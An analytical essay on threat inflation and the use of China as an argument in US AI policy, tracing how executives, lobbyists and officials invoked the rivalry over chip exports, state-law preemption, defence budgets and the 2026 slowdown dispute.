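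Exaggeration is easier when officials hold information that the public can't check. Kaufmann's main case is the Iraq war. Before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the White House released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons and withheld forty caveats and dissents, some on critical points. Secrecy can also protect an exaggeration that the president doesn't believe. During the missile gap controversy, Eisenhower had reassuring evidence but wouldn't reveal it.

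The benefits of a big threat also go to a few people, while everyone shares the costs. Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter for the Cato Institute, explains that taxpayers have little reason to spend months learning about foreign missiles to save a few dollars each, but a missile maker has a strong reason to learn about them. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder adds that such groups trade support. A navy that wants ships backs an army that wants a campaign abroad, and together they promote the idea that the country will be safe only if it expands. The missile gap fits this only in part. The Air Force, Convair and the Democrats all gained from the same high forecast of Soviet missiles, but the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, issued lower forecasts that proved closest to the truth. Few people at the CIA took the lower forecasts seriously at the time, partly because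 they suited the two services' budgets.

Finally, officials rarely suffer for overestimating a threat. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, writes that politicians often lose much more by seeming to underestimate one, and quotes the observation that "no one has such strong incentives to work to deflate threats". The office that failed to predict the Soviet bomb disappeared, while Kennedy won the presidency after overestimating Soviet missile strength. There are exceptions. In 2012 Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat. This hurt Romney, but mainly because he seemed to be underestimating terrorism.

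### When overestimating is prudent

Many realist scholars, who stress that states can never be sure of one another's intentions, think that much of what looks like threat inflation is reasonable caution. As Thrall and Cramer summarise this view, leaders have to act before they know the facts, and can tell which fears were excessive only in hindsight.

The argument assumes that being caught unprepared is much worse than preparing. Suppose preparing for a threat would fully protect the country, and being caught unprepared would do 50 times as much harm as preparing. Preparing is then worthwhile if the threat has more than a 1 in 50 chance of being real. By this test, the threat of a German bomb easily justified the Manhattan Project in 1942, when such a bomb might have decided the war, but it no longer did in December 1944.

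But the argument justifies acting on a small chance, not reporting it as a large one. If analysts add a safety margin to their estimate and politicians then add their own, the country prepares for a greater danger than anyone believes exists. A government can also take precautions when its analysts honestly report a low estimate. In 1947 the American government began building a system to detect foreign nuclear tests, although its analysts thought a Soviet bomb was years away, and the system detected the Soviet test in 1949.

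Preparing for a threat can also be dangerous. A rival may see the preparation as a threat and respond in kind, which Rosenberg and many others call the security dilemma. Parkinson and Potter write that the missile-gap controversy led directly to the U-2 flight that the Soviets shot down in May 1960. Overestimating a rival can do more harm when the proposed response is to drop a safety rule, because an unneeded exemption from testing might allow a catastrophic accident, whereas unneeded missiles mostly waste money.

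### How far the comparison with AI holds

The incentives in AI are similar. AI companies and security agencies know things the public doesn't, and some of them gain if the public fears China. The German case is also a reason to ask anyone who proposes a Manhattan Project for AI what discovery about China would make them stop.

Progress in AI is harder to compare than weapons were in earlier arms races. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, notes that people could then count battleships, missiles or bombs. AI has many possible measures, such as research spending, chips and business adoption, and there is so little agreement about which ones matter that a careful selection can support almost any conclusion. A satellite ended the missile gap in about a year, but no photograph could settle a similar claim about AI.

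In another respect, outsiders can judge a rival's capabilities more easily than they could in 1960. No American had ever seen a Soviet ICBM then, but anyone can now download and test many of the leading Chinese models. Outsiders learn little this way about models that Chinese companies or the army don't release.

Lewis also argues that software is hard to turn into national power. A missile on a launcher is a threat as it stands, but a better AI model has to change how factories, laboratories or armies work before it shifts the balance between countries. This seems right for most uses, but less so for hacking, where the software can do the damage itself. Even someone who knew exactly how good China's models were could therefore misjudge what China would gain from them.

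The 1949 case shows that analysts can also underestimate a rival. They were confident that the Soviets lacked an essential material and that export controls were working, and they explained away the evidence from Bitterfeld. Someone who infers today that China must be far behind because it can't buy enough advanced chips could be making the same mistake.

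## Who in the AI industry has invoked China, and what did they ask for?

American technology executives began warning about Chinese AI in 2017, the year China's government announced its plan to lead the field. Since then, they and their lobbyists have used the warning to ask for research money, lighter privacy rules, bigger defence budgets and relief from state safety laws. Some have used it to ask for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and others for looser ones.

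The fullest history of these requests is Transformer's article on how Silicon Valley persuaded Washington that the US was in an AI race with China. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by Liu, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hashim and Snell, who traced how companies used the China story to support export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The article pairs advertisements, industry papers and congressional testimony with the policies each speaker wanted and the money some of them stood to make. It concludes that the industry has overstated the race, while acknowledging that some promoters believe in it. All of its examples involve someone invoking China, so they don't show how much AI lobbying is done without mentioning China.

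Hashim edits Transformer, and the article discloses that the publication's main funder is part of this history. The funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until recently. It also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's policy of keeping advanced chips from China. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. The article therefore comes from people with ties to one side of the dispute over chip sales. However, it counts that side among the promoters of the race story, and most of its examples are public statements that anyone can check.

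In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants stricter regulation of large technology companies, compiled a timeline to show how the AI race with China had gone from "a sporadic talking point" to "an increasingly institutionalized position", backed by joint bodies of officials, soldiers and executives. Its clearest example is Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission closed in October 2021, and that month Schmidt and another of its leaders founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation with the same goals.

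### Money for research

In November 2017, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a Washington conference that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. He wanted the government to spend more on basic research and let in more foreign scientists. Google would have gained from both, but so would its competitors and universities.

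In 2021, his commission warned that China could take the lead within the next decade. This was about six years later than the earlier forecast, but the requests had grown. Besides money for research and chip factories, the commissioners wanted a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer describes the commission as full of industry insiders. However, the AI Now Institute points out that the commissioners also considered the industry's concentration in a few firms a threat to American competitiveness, a view that did not suit the largest companies.

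Schmidt's new organisation was warier of regulation. In 2022, it contrasted the United States with the European Union, which was then debating its AI law, and recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance". The AI Now Institute complains that the organisation never clearly defined these approaches.

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, privately told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, according to the New Yorker. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", as Transformer recounts. One official's opinion can't settle whether Altman believed his claim, but it deserves more weight than an outsider's guess because intelligence officials presumably had their own information about China.

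### Privacy and facial recognition

In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if American law held back innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He asked for privacy rules that left companies room to develop the technology. A press photographer captured his notes for the hearing, which contained a similar argument against breaking up Facebook.

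In 2016, Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square for publicity while he was courting the Chinese government. His view of China may have since changed for good reasons, as Beijing never let Facebook back in. But his interests had also changed, from gaining access to the Chinese market to limiting new regulation at home in 2018.

The same argument came up in 2022, when Congress was considering a federal privacy law. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued that the bill could hurt American companies during "a global race with China to lead the world in AI". The AI Now Institute replies that this treats China as a place without privacy rules, when its government had been passing data protection laws. Those laws restrict what data Chinese companies may collect and use, though they do little to restrain the Chinese state.

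### Defence budgets

Palantir and Scale AI, which both sold AI, asked the Pentagon to spend more on it. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, presented the choice as "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". In 2023, Alexandr Wang of Scale told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that brought new technology into its armed forces fastest would win.

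The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale received a $249 million deal in 2022. The Palantir figure is a ceiling, and the government may end up paying far less. These figures don't show that the warnings won the contracts, and Scale got its deal the year before Wang's testimony.

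In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper also cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, attributes the cold-war framing largely to officials and policy pundits who see AI's military uses as vital to national security. It also reports critics' complaints that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, writes that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of a race to superintelligence. That phrase covers both officials and companies, so the two accounts are compatible. Neither supports the idea that the industry invented the rivalry and persuaded an uninterested government of it.

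### Safety laws, copyright and data centres

By 2023, some investors were citing China to argue against AI safety rules as a whole. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in an essay that year that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not.

The following year his firm paid for a website opposing SB 1047, California's safety-testing bill. The site claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged visitors to contact their state assembly representatives. The slogan doesn't address the hardest part of the argument, which is how much the tests would have slowed anyone down. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most of the start-ups that a firm like Andreessen Horowitz invests in would not have had to test anything. Some might still have suffered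 if they built their products on a larger company's model.

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, giving American companies a Chinese competitor they could name. In March, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for its upcoming AI Action Plan. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI invoked the country in every proposal. OpenAI wanted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" to prevail over the authoritarian AI of the Chinese Communist Party. To that end, it asked the government to speed up data centre construction, use more AI itself, protect the training of models on copyrighted work, and shield companies from a growing number of state laws.

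China is a fairly good reason for the requests about data centres, because computing power limits what a company can train, and a country that takes years to approve a power line could lose ground to one that takes months. It is a weaker reason for the request about copyright. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would train on whatever they liked, so American companies would lose the race if they couldn't rely on fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. But a court or Congress could let companies train and still make them pay authors, and the issue would then be how much the licences cost. OpenAI had a direct interest in how this was decided, since newspapers and authors were suing it at the time. It presented its request as keeping to existing law, while Transformer describes it as rolling back restrictions. American courts had not yet settled which description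 was right.

Some state laws would slow the training of new models much more than others. OpenAI argued that companies couldn't cope with so many different laws at once, and this would be true to some extent even if China had no AI industry.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that Altman called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" at a Senate hearing in May 2025. In May 2023, he had gone much further, telling senators that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. By 2025, DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could come close to OpenAI's best work, which is a legitimate reason to worry more about delay. OpenAI had also become a much bigger business, with more to lose from licensing.

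### Advertising and election money

Companies also pay others to make the argument to the public. Meta funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China, with the message that the country must "protect America's competitive edge". The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Viewers who didn't look up the group's funding could easily think it was independent. Meta has also launched two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and one to support state candidates who share its views.

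Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, supports both Democrats and Republicans. Fortune (2025) quotes its promise to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China to AI superiority, or make it harder to spread AI's benefits. China is only part of the group's stated case. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, an affiliate called American Mission ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", but never explicitly mentioned AI.

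An offshoot of the network, Build American AI, works on legislation instead of elections. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation of AI.

Executives and politicians also make the case to each other in person. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) describes the Hill and Valley Forum, a gathering of technology executives and federal lawmakers in Washington in March 2026, where China was their common enemy. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave the keynote address.

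### Influencers and fake accounts

In spring 2026, WIRED reported that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat (Capelouto, 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*). In November, Philip Dowdell described a larger set of campaigns in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a campaign group that investigates AI companies.

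Dowdell searched X for posts whose shortened links passed through the same tracking address before reaching an article. Several clues connected that address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. Many of the links led to pages whose web addresses listed the firm as the source of the traffic. Dowdell found more than 8,000 of these posts, most of them not about AI. At least two dozen of the campaigns were about AI, and more than 80 influencers were probably paid to take part in them. Most of the posts didn't indicate that they were ads. Urban Legend declined to comment.

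The campaigns covered more than the Chinese threat. Their most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and out of step with the Trump administration, and that the administration was right about China and chips. One promoted article described the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a move "to ensure American AI dominance". Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI.

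The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they don't show who its clients were. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted the work of an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group that has links to the former White House AI czar David Sacks and doesn't disclose its donors. An article in favour of Nvidia's chip sales might come from Nvidia, a political ally of the administration, or someone else who wanted the sales to go ahead.

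It is even less clear who was behind a network of more than 400 apparently fake accounts, most of which posed as ordinary Americans. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. From November 2025, the accounts posted thousands of times, mostly in support of Nvidia's position on export controls. They insulted members of Congress from both parties who criticised chip sales, attacked Anthropic's views on safety, and dismissed calls to slow the industry down. Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find their source. The network also supported a militia in Sudan's civil war, so it probably works for several unrelated clients.

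### Is China behind the opposition to data centres?

Many Americans object to data centres near their homes, often because they fear higher electricity bills. In spring 2026, some of the industry's allies attributed the opposition to Chinese influence. According to Capelouto, Kelly wrote that China couldn't build more than the United States, so it was trying to persuade Americans to hold themselves back. Kelly cited a Washington Free Beacon article about reports in Chinese state media on the energy costs of American data centres. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI's dangers with two Chinese scientists, Kelly said lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

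The evidence Kelly cited shows that Chinese state media reported on the dispute, not that they caused it or had much influence on it. Samm Sacks of New America told Capelouto that Chinese outlets tend to take up arguments Americans are already having, and are probably "riding that wave". Other experts also thought it far-fetched that China was meaningfully driving the opposition. AI makes foreign propaganda cheaper to produce, but whether such campaigns change public opinion remains an open question, according to DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*. Similarly, the accounts that defended Nvidia may have persuaded hardly anyone.

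People who make the usual rivalry argument, that a regulation would help China, can still debate that point with the regulation's supporters. Kelly's claim that China is behind the supporters gives listeners a reason to ignore them, even though a resident's complaint about an electricity bill is no less accurate if a Chinese newspaper has repeated it.

### The same rival, opposite requests

The clearest disagreement is between Anthropic and Nvidia. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, and wants tighter controls on chips. In a 2024 essay, he described an "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would build AI quickly while denying key chips to their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democratic. Countries that refused would face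 a militarily superior alliance.

Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Jensen Huang, who made this case as the company's chief executive, resigned in November 2026, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). David Sacks similarly thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also resisted stronger controls.

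Each policy suits the company that proposes it. Nvidia loses a sale whenever the government stops a Chinese customer from buying its chips. Anthropic sells access to models, so controls on chips hold back its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. Tight controls also fit Anthropic's stated mission of making AI safe, since a bigger American lead would leave more time for safety work. But Amodei argued in January 2025 that export controls were not a way to avoid competing with China, because American companies would still need to have better models.

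Both companies would profit from the policies they asked for, but that is weak evidence that their stated reasons were pretexts, because the same is true of almost every company that lobbies. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, and that 95% of strategic speakers and 90% of sincere ones ask for something that benefits their employer. Learning that a request benefits the employer then raises the chance that the speaker is strategic from 50% to about 51%.

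The figure could be as high as 90% because people tend to work where their beliefs are welcome. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were alarmed at how fast it was moving, so they had their fears before they had a business that profits from them. Someone who thinks chip sales strengthen America will also be more comfortable at Nvidia than someone who thinks they arm a rival. And people who spend years in a job hear the best arguments for their employer's position much more often than the best arguments against it, so their beliefs can be sincere but badly biased.

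A company's actions are more informative when its argument costs it money. In September 2025, Anthropic cut off companies under majority Chinese ownership and expected this to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says about China. It isn't conclusive, because the decision also made it harder for Chinese competitors to train their models on Anthropic's and may have pleased officials in Washington.

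In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy infrastructure to beat China. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and Transformer puts its size at more than $1.5 billion. This could be seen as profiting from the alarm he raised or as putting money behind his forecast. But the investments would pay off in any AI boom, whether or not China was close behind, so they are good evidence that he believes in the boom but not that he fears China.

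## Which government decisions on AI have been defended by pointing to China?

American officials have cited China both when they imposed limits on AI companies and when they lifted them. Sometimes China was the main reason they gave. At other times it was one of several, or they brought it up only after the decision.

### Chip sales

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and said it would normally refuse one. It also restricted sales of the machines that make such chips, and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without permission. The department said it acted because China used the technology to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights.

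Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in basic technologies such as advanced chips.

These two reasons lead to different rules. If a government is worried about weapons, it should care who buys a chip and how they use it, and it might allow a sale to a Chinese hospital. It should oppose even that sale if it wants the largest possible lead. Biden's officials argued that a distinction between civilian and military buyers was hard to enforce, because China pushes civilian companies to share technology with its army. This is plausible, but it means the military reason can justify almost any restriction.

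The department faced few checks when it wrote the new controls on chipmakers, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual procedures for making rules and challenging them in court. The department therefore issued the rule first and invited comments afterwards.

Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China, and the department tightened its limits in October 2023 to cover those. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025, the Trump administration required licences for the H20 too, but in July it told Nvidia it would grant them.

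Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed and China had been holding back. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. In December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%. He said the sales would be compatible with national security and support American jobs.

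Lutnick's point about dependence has some merit, because programmers who have learned Nvidia's software find it hard to switch. But Chinese officials soon began discouraging companies from buying the H20, and companies can't become dependent on chips that Beijing keeps them from buying. China's military can't have changed much between April and July, but the trade talks had progressed, so they better explain the timing.

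### Biden's order and the AI Action Plan

When Trump cancelled Biden's AI order in January 2025, he ended a requirement that companies training the largest models tell the government about the training and share their safety test results.

China played a limited part in Trump's decision to cancel Biden's order on AI. The replacement order Trump signed three days later doesn't mention the country. In it, he called existing policies barriers to American innovation and asked for AI free from "ideological bias". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recounts that he also told his agencies to plan how to sustain America's global dominance in AI. The Republican platform of 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, partly because Republicans thought it imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the cancellation, but American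 markets took about a week to react, so the shock can't explain the decision, though it made it easier to defend.

The race is much more prominent in the plan that followed in July 2025, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The White House compared the contest to the space race and argued that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Garekar describes the plan as a blueprint for faster innovation and less federal scrutiny, and several of its 90-plus measures fit that description. Officials were to review the Federal Trade Commission's past AI investigations for any that held back innovation, and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund projects there.

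But the plan also contained new checks. The White House wanted a federal centre to test advanced models for national security risks, and wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers. It also proposed tracking the location of exported chips to keep them out of China.

The Action Plan encouraged companies to publish their models' weights so that people around the world would build on American AI rather than a rival's. Six months earlier, in its last days, Biden's Commerce Department had instead issued a rule requiring companies to get a licence before sending the unpublished weights of the most powerful models to most countries, mainly to keep the weights from China. Trump's Commerce Department dropped that rule in May 2025, before it took effect, complaining that it would have burdened companies and offended friendly governments. The Action Plan still favoured secrecy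 for some models, and asked the government to help companies protect them from spies and thieves.

### State laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This would have removed the main source of AI regulation in the United States without putting a federal law in its place. Supporters argued that companies couldn't compete with China if they had to follow dozens of different state laws. They also pointed to the cost of complying with those laws, which would be a problem for companies even without Chinese competition.

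The bill was more than a thousand pages long. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium by linking it to federal money for broadband. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican whose state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn backed out because she thought the exceptions for children and artists were too weak. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, and Cruz voted with the majority. Cruz said China hated the moratorium, as did California's governor and a teachers' union leader. He did not mention the many Republican governors and attorneys general who had also opposed it.

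Blackburn objected that Congress shouldn't block state protections before passing federal ones. Someone can hold that view and still want very much to beat China, so the vote doesn't show that senators had stopped worrying about China.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but they failed. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. He wrote that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that its companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. In the same order, he asked for a federal law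 to replace the state rules, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. But by mid-September 2026, according to Garekar, Congress had not attempted any comprehensive AI law.

### The postponed order of May 2026

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off a ceremony to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity a few hours before it was due. The order would have directed agencies to use AI to defend the government's networks. It would also have created a voluntary framework for the government to see new models before release, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). The order grew out of concern about powerful systems such as Anthropic's Mythos, which was then unreleased, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026).

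Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI security, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (Associated Press, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). He also said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and thought it "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

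A voluntary review seems unlikely to have made the United States lose its lead, since a company in a hurry could decline to take part. Some companies might have felt unable to refuse a government that buys their products. But the order Trump signed in June also left the choice to companies, so he can't have objected to voluntary review itself. He may have objected to how long the review would last or to some other detail.

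Some of Nextgov's anonymous sources gave a more mundane reason, that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Both reasons could be true. If the absences mattered most, China was a pretext, but Nextgov reported that the cause wasn't entirely clear.

### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people at AI companies wanted the government's help to slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 of them signed a letter in July asking the government to build the means to control the pace of AI development. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep growing its models at full speed. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

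On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic to report incidents and track its safety practices, whatever other companies did. He also wanted common standards among democracies, negotiations with authoritarian governments such as China's, and an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate.

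Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support. Altman said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, as NPR reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). But Jensen Huang, then running Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger.

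Amodei had partly anticipated the objection that China would catch up. In his essay, he asked Washington to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of Chinese hands. He also called for action against smugglers and against China's remote use of foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). If those measures worked, American companies could slow down without giving up as much of their lead.

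Trump answered the next day, "We're leading China in AI," and said he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". He allowed that guardrails were possible but complained that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen. On 14 September he wrote on social media of a "SICK conspiracy" to limit AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The Korean report *역겨운 음모, 中만 반겨* (Jeong Seung-pil, 정승필, 2026) adds that he named China as the only country that would welcome it. Trump also warned against killing the goose that lays the golden eggs, and argued that the government already had enough legal power over AI companies.

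Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He also argued that AI companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and that Congress was less qualified than they were to understand the technology. He told NBC that he would call members back for a vote "if we had a solution", as Phifer (2026) reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted "decisive action now" to slow development.

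Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made his strongest statements about China before Amodei's essay appeared. In June he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). On 8 September he told a Breitbart event that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). When members of Congress asked him a week later about the growing alarm, he replied that AI companies could "stop any time they want to" (KTRH, *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"*, 2026).

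Johnson said much the same about the companies, as did David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Sacks wrote to the executives who wanted to slow down, "I support your decision to be responsible."

This is difficult to reconcile with the warnings about China. If a slowdown would let China win the race, it would do so whether the companies chose it or Congress imposed it, so anyone who thinks losing would be a catastrophe should oppose both. Perhaps Bessent, Johnson and Sacks didn't believe the companies would really stop, or they may have objected to regulation more than to delay. A company can end a voluntary pause as soon as China gets too close, while Congress might take years to repeal a law. Congress could address that reasonable worry by writing an expiry date into the law.

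Sacks also told the executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A company can hold back its own products without permission, but competitors that agree to do so together may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver. Much like the two countries in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, each AI company may prefer that everyone slow down but still lose by slowing down alone.

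Trump's confidence about the American lead also weakens his case. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI and said, "we're leading by a lot". A country with a big lead can give up some of it for safety with less risk of falling behind. Trump could reply that the lead is big only because nobody has slowed down, but he would then have to say how much of it the country would lose in a slowdown of a given length.

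His claim that China would welcome limits on AI is also doubtful. China's Foreign Ministry objected to the calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", according to the Axios article *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy of containment. China had its own reason to attack an essay that asked for tighter chip controls, and it might privately have welcomed an American pause, but its public position was closer to Trump's than to Amodei's.

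Some of the replies had nothing to do with China. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that would protect Anthropic from newer competitors. He also suggested that the companies feared lawsuits if someone used their products in a damaging cyberattack. Trump, by contrast, found it suspicious that executives were asking for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

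The dispute ended, for the time being, in a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, after a White House lunch with Amodei, Musk, Huang and others, Trump announced that he and the companies had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology. Johnson, who had suggested such a meeting earlier in the month, predicted that it would go down as one of the most historic ever (Turton, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). The promise of external reviews was more than the administration had offered two weeks earlier. But Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing", and because it is voluntary, a company can break its promises without breaking the law.

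Meanwhile, Bessent was negotiating with China. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo reported that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with Chinese officials. By November the two governments had set up a dialogue on testing advanced models and warning each other about serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting. Neither government committed to slowing down. A joint slowdown that each side could verify would answer most of the objection that China would overtake the United States, but China's opposition to a slowdown suggests that such an agreement wasn't possible in September.

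### The same rival on both sides

Officials have cited China to defend opposite policies on both who may buy AI chips and who may have AI models.

| Policy | Who adopted or backed it | The reason involving China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict chip sales | Biden administration, October 2022 | The chips strengthen China's military |
| Allow some chip sales | Trump administration, July and December 2025 | Chinese developers will depend on American technology |
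| Keep model weights secret | Biden administration, January 2025 | China could obtain the most powerful models |
| Publish model weights | AI Action Plan, July 2025; Bessent, September 2026 | The world will otherwise build on Chinese models |

One way to read this table is that the rivalry argument fits any conclusion. If officials can cite China as a reason to sell a chip and as a reason not to, then citing China does very little to show whether either decision is wise. The H20 is the best example, because the same administration restricted its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July.

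The other reading is that officials disagree about what it means to win. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead in the technology itself, and on that view every advanced chip that reaches China is a loss. The Action Plan's goal was the largest "ecosystem", meaning that as many people as possible would use American chips and models. On that view, a Chinese company that builds on Nvidia's chips can be a gain, so two people who fear China equally could still disagree about the sale.

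This explains most of the difference between the Biden and Trump administrations. It also makes sense of an argument Bessent made to Congress in September 2026. He said that Chinese firms were distilling closed American models, and that developing more open-source AI in America was key to pushing back (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Publishing a model can't stop Chinese companies from copying it, since they could download it. But it might win over users who would otherwise choose a free Chinese model, which is what matters if winning means having the most users.

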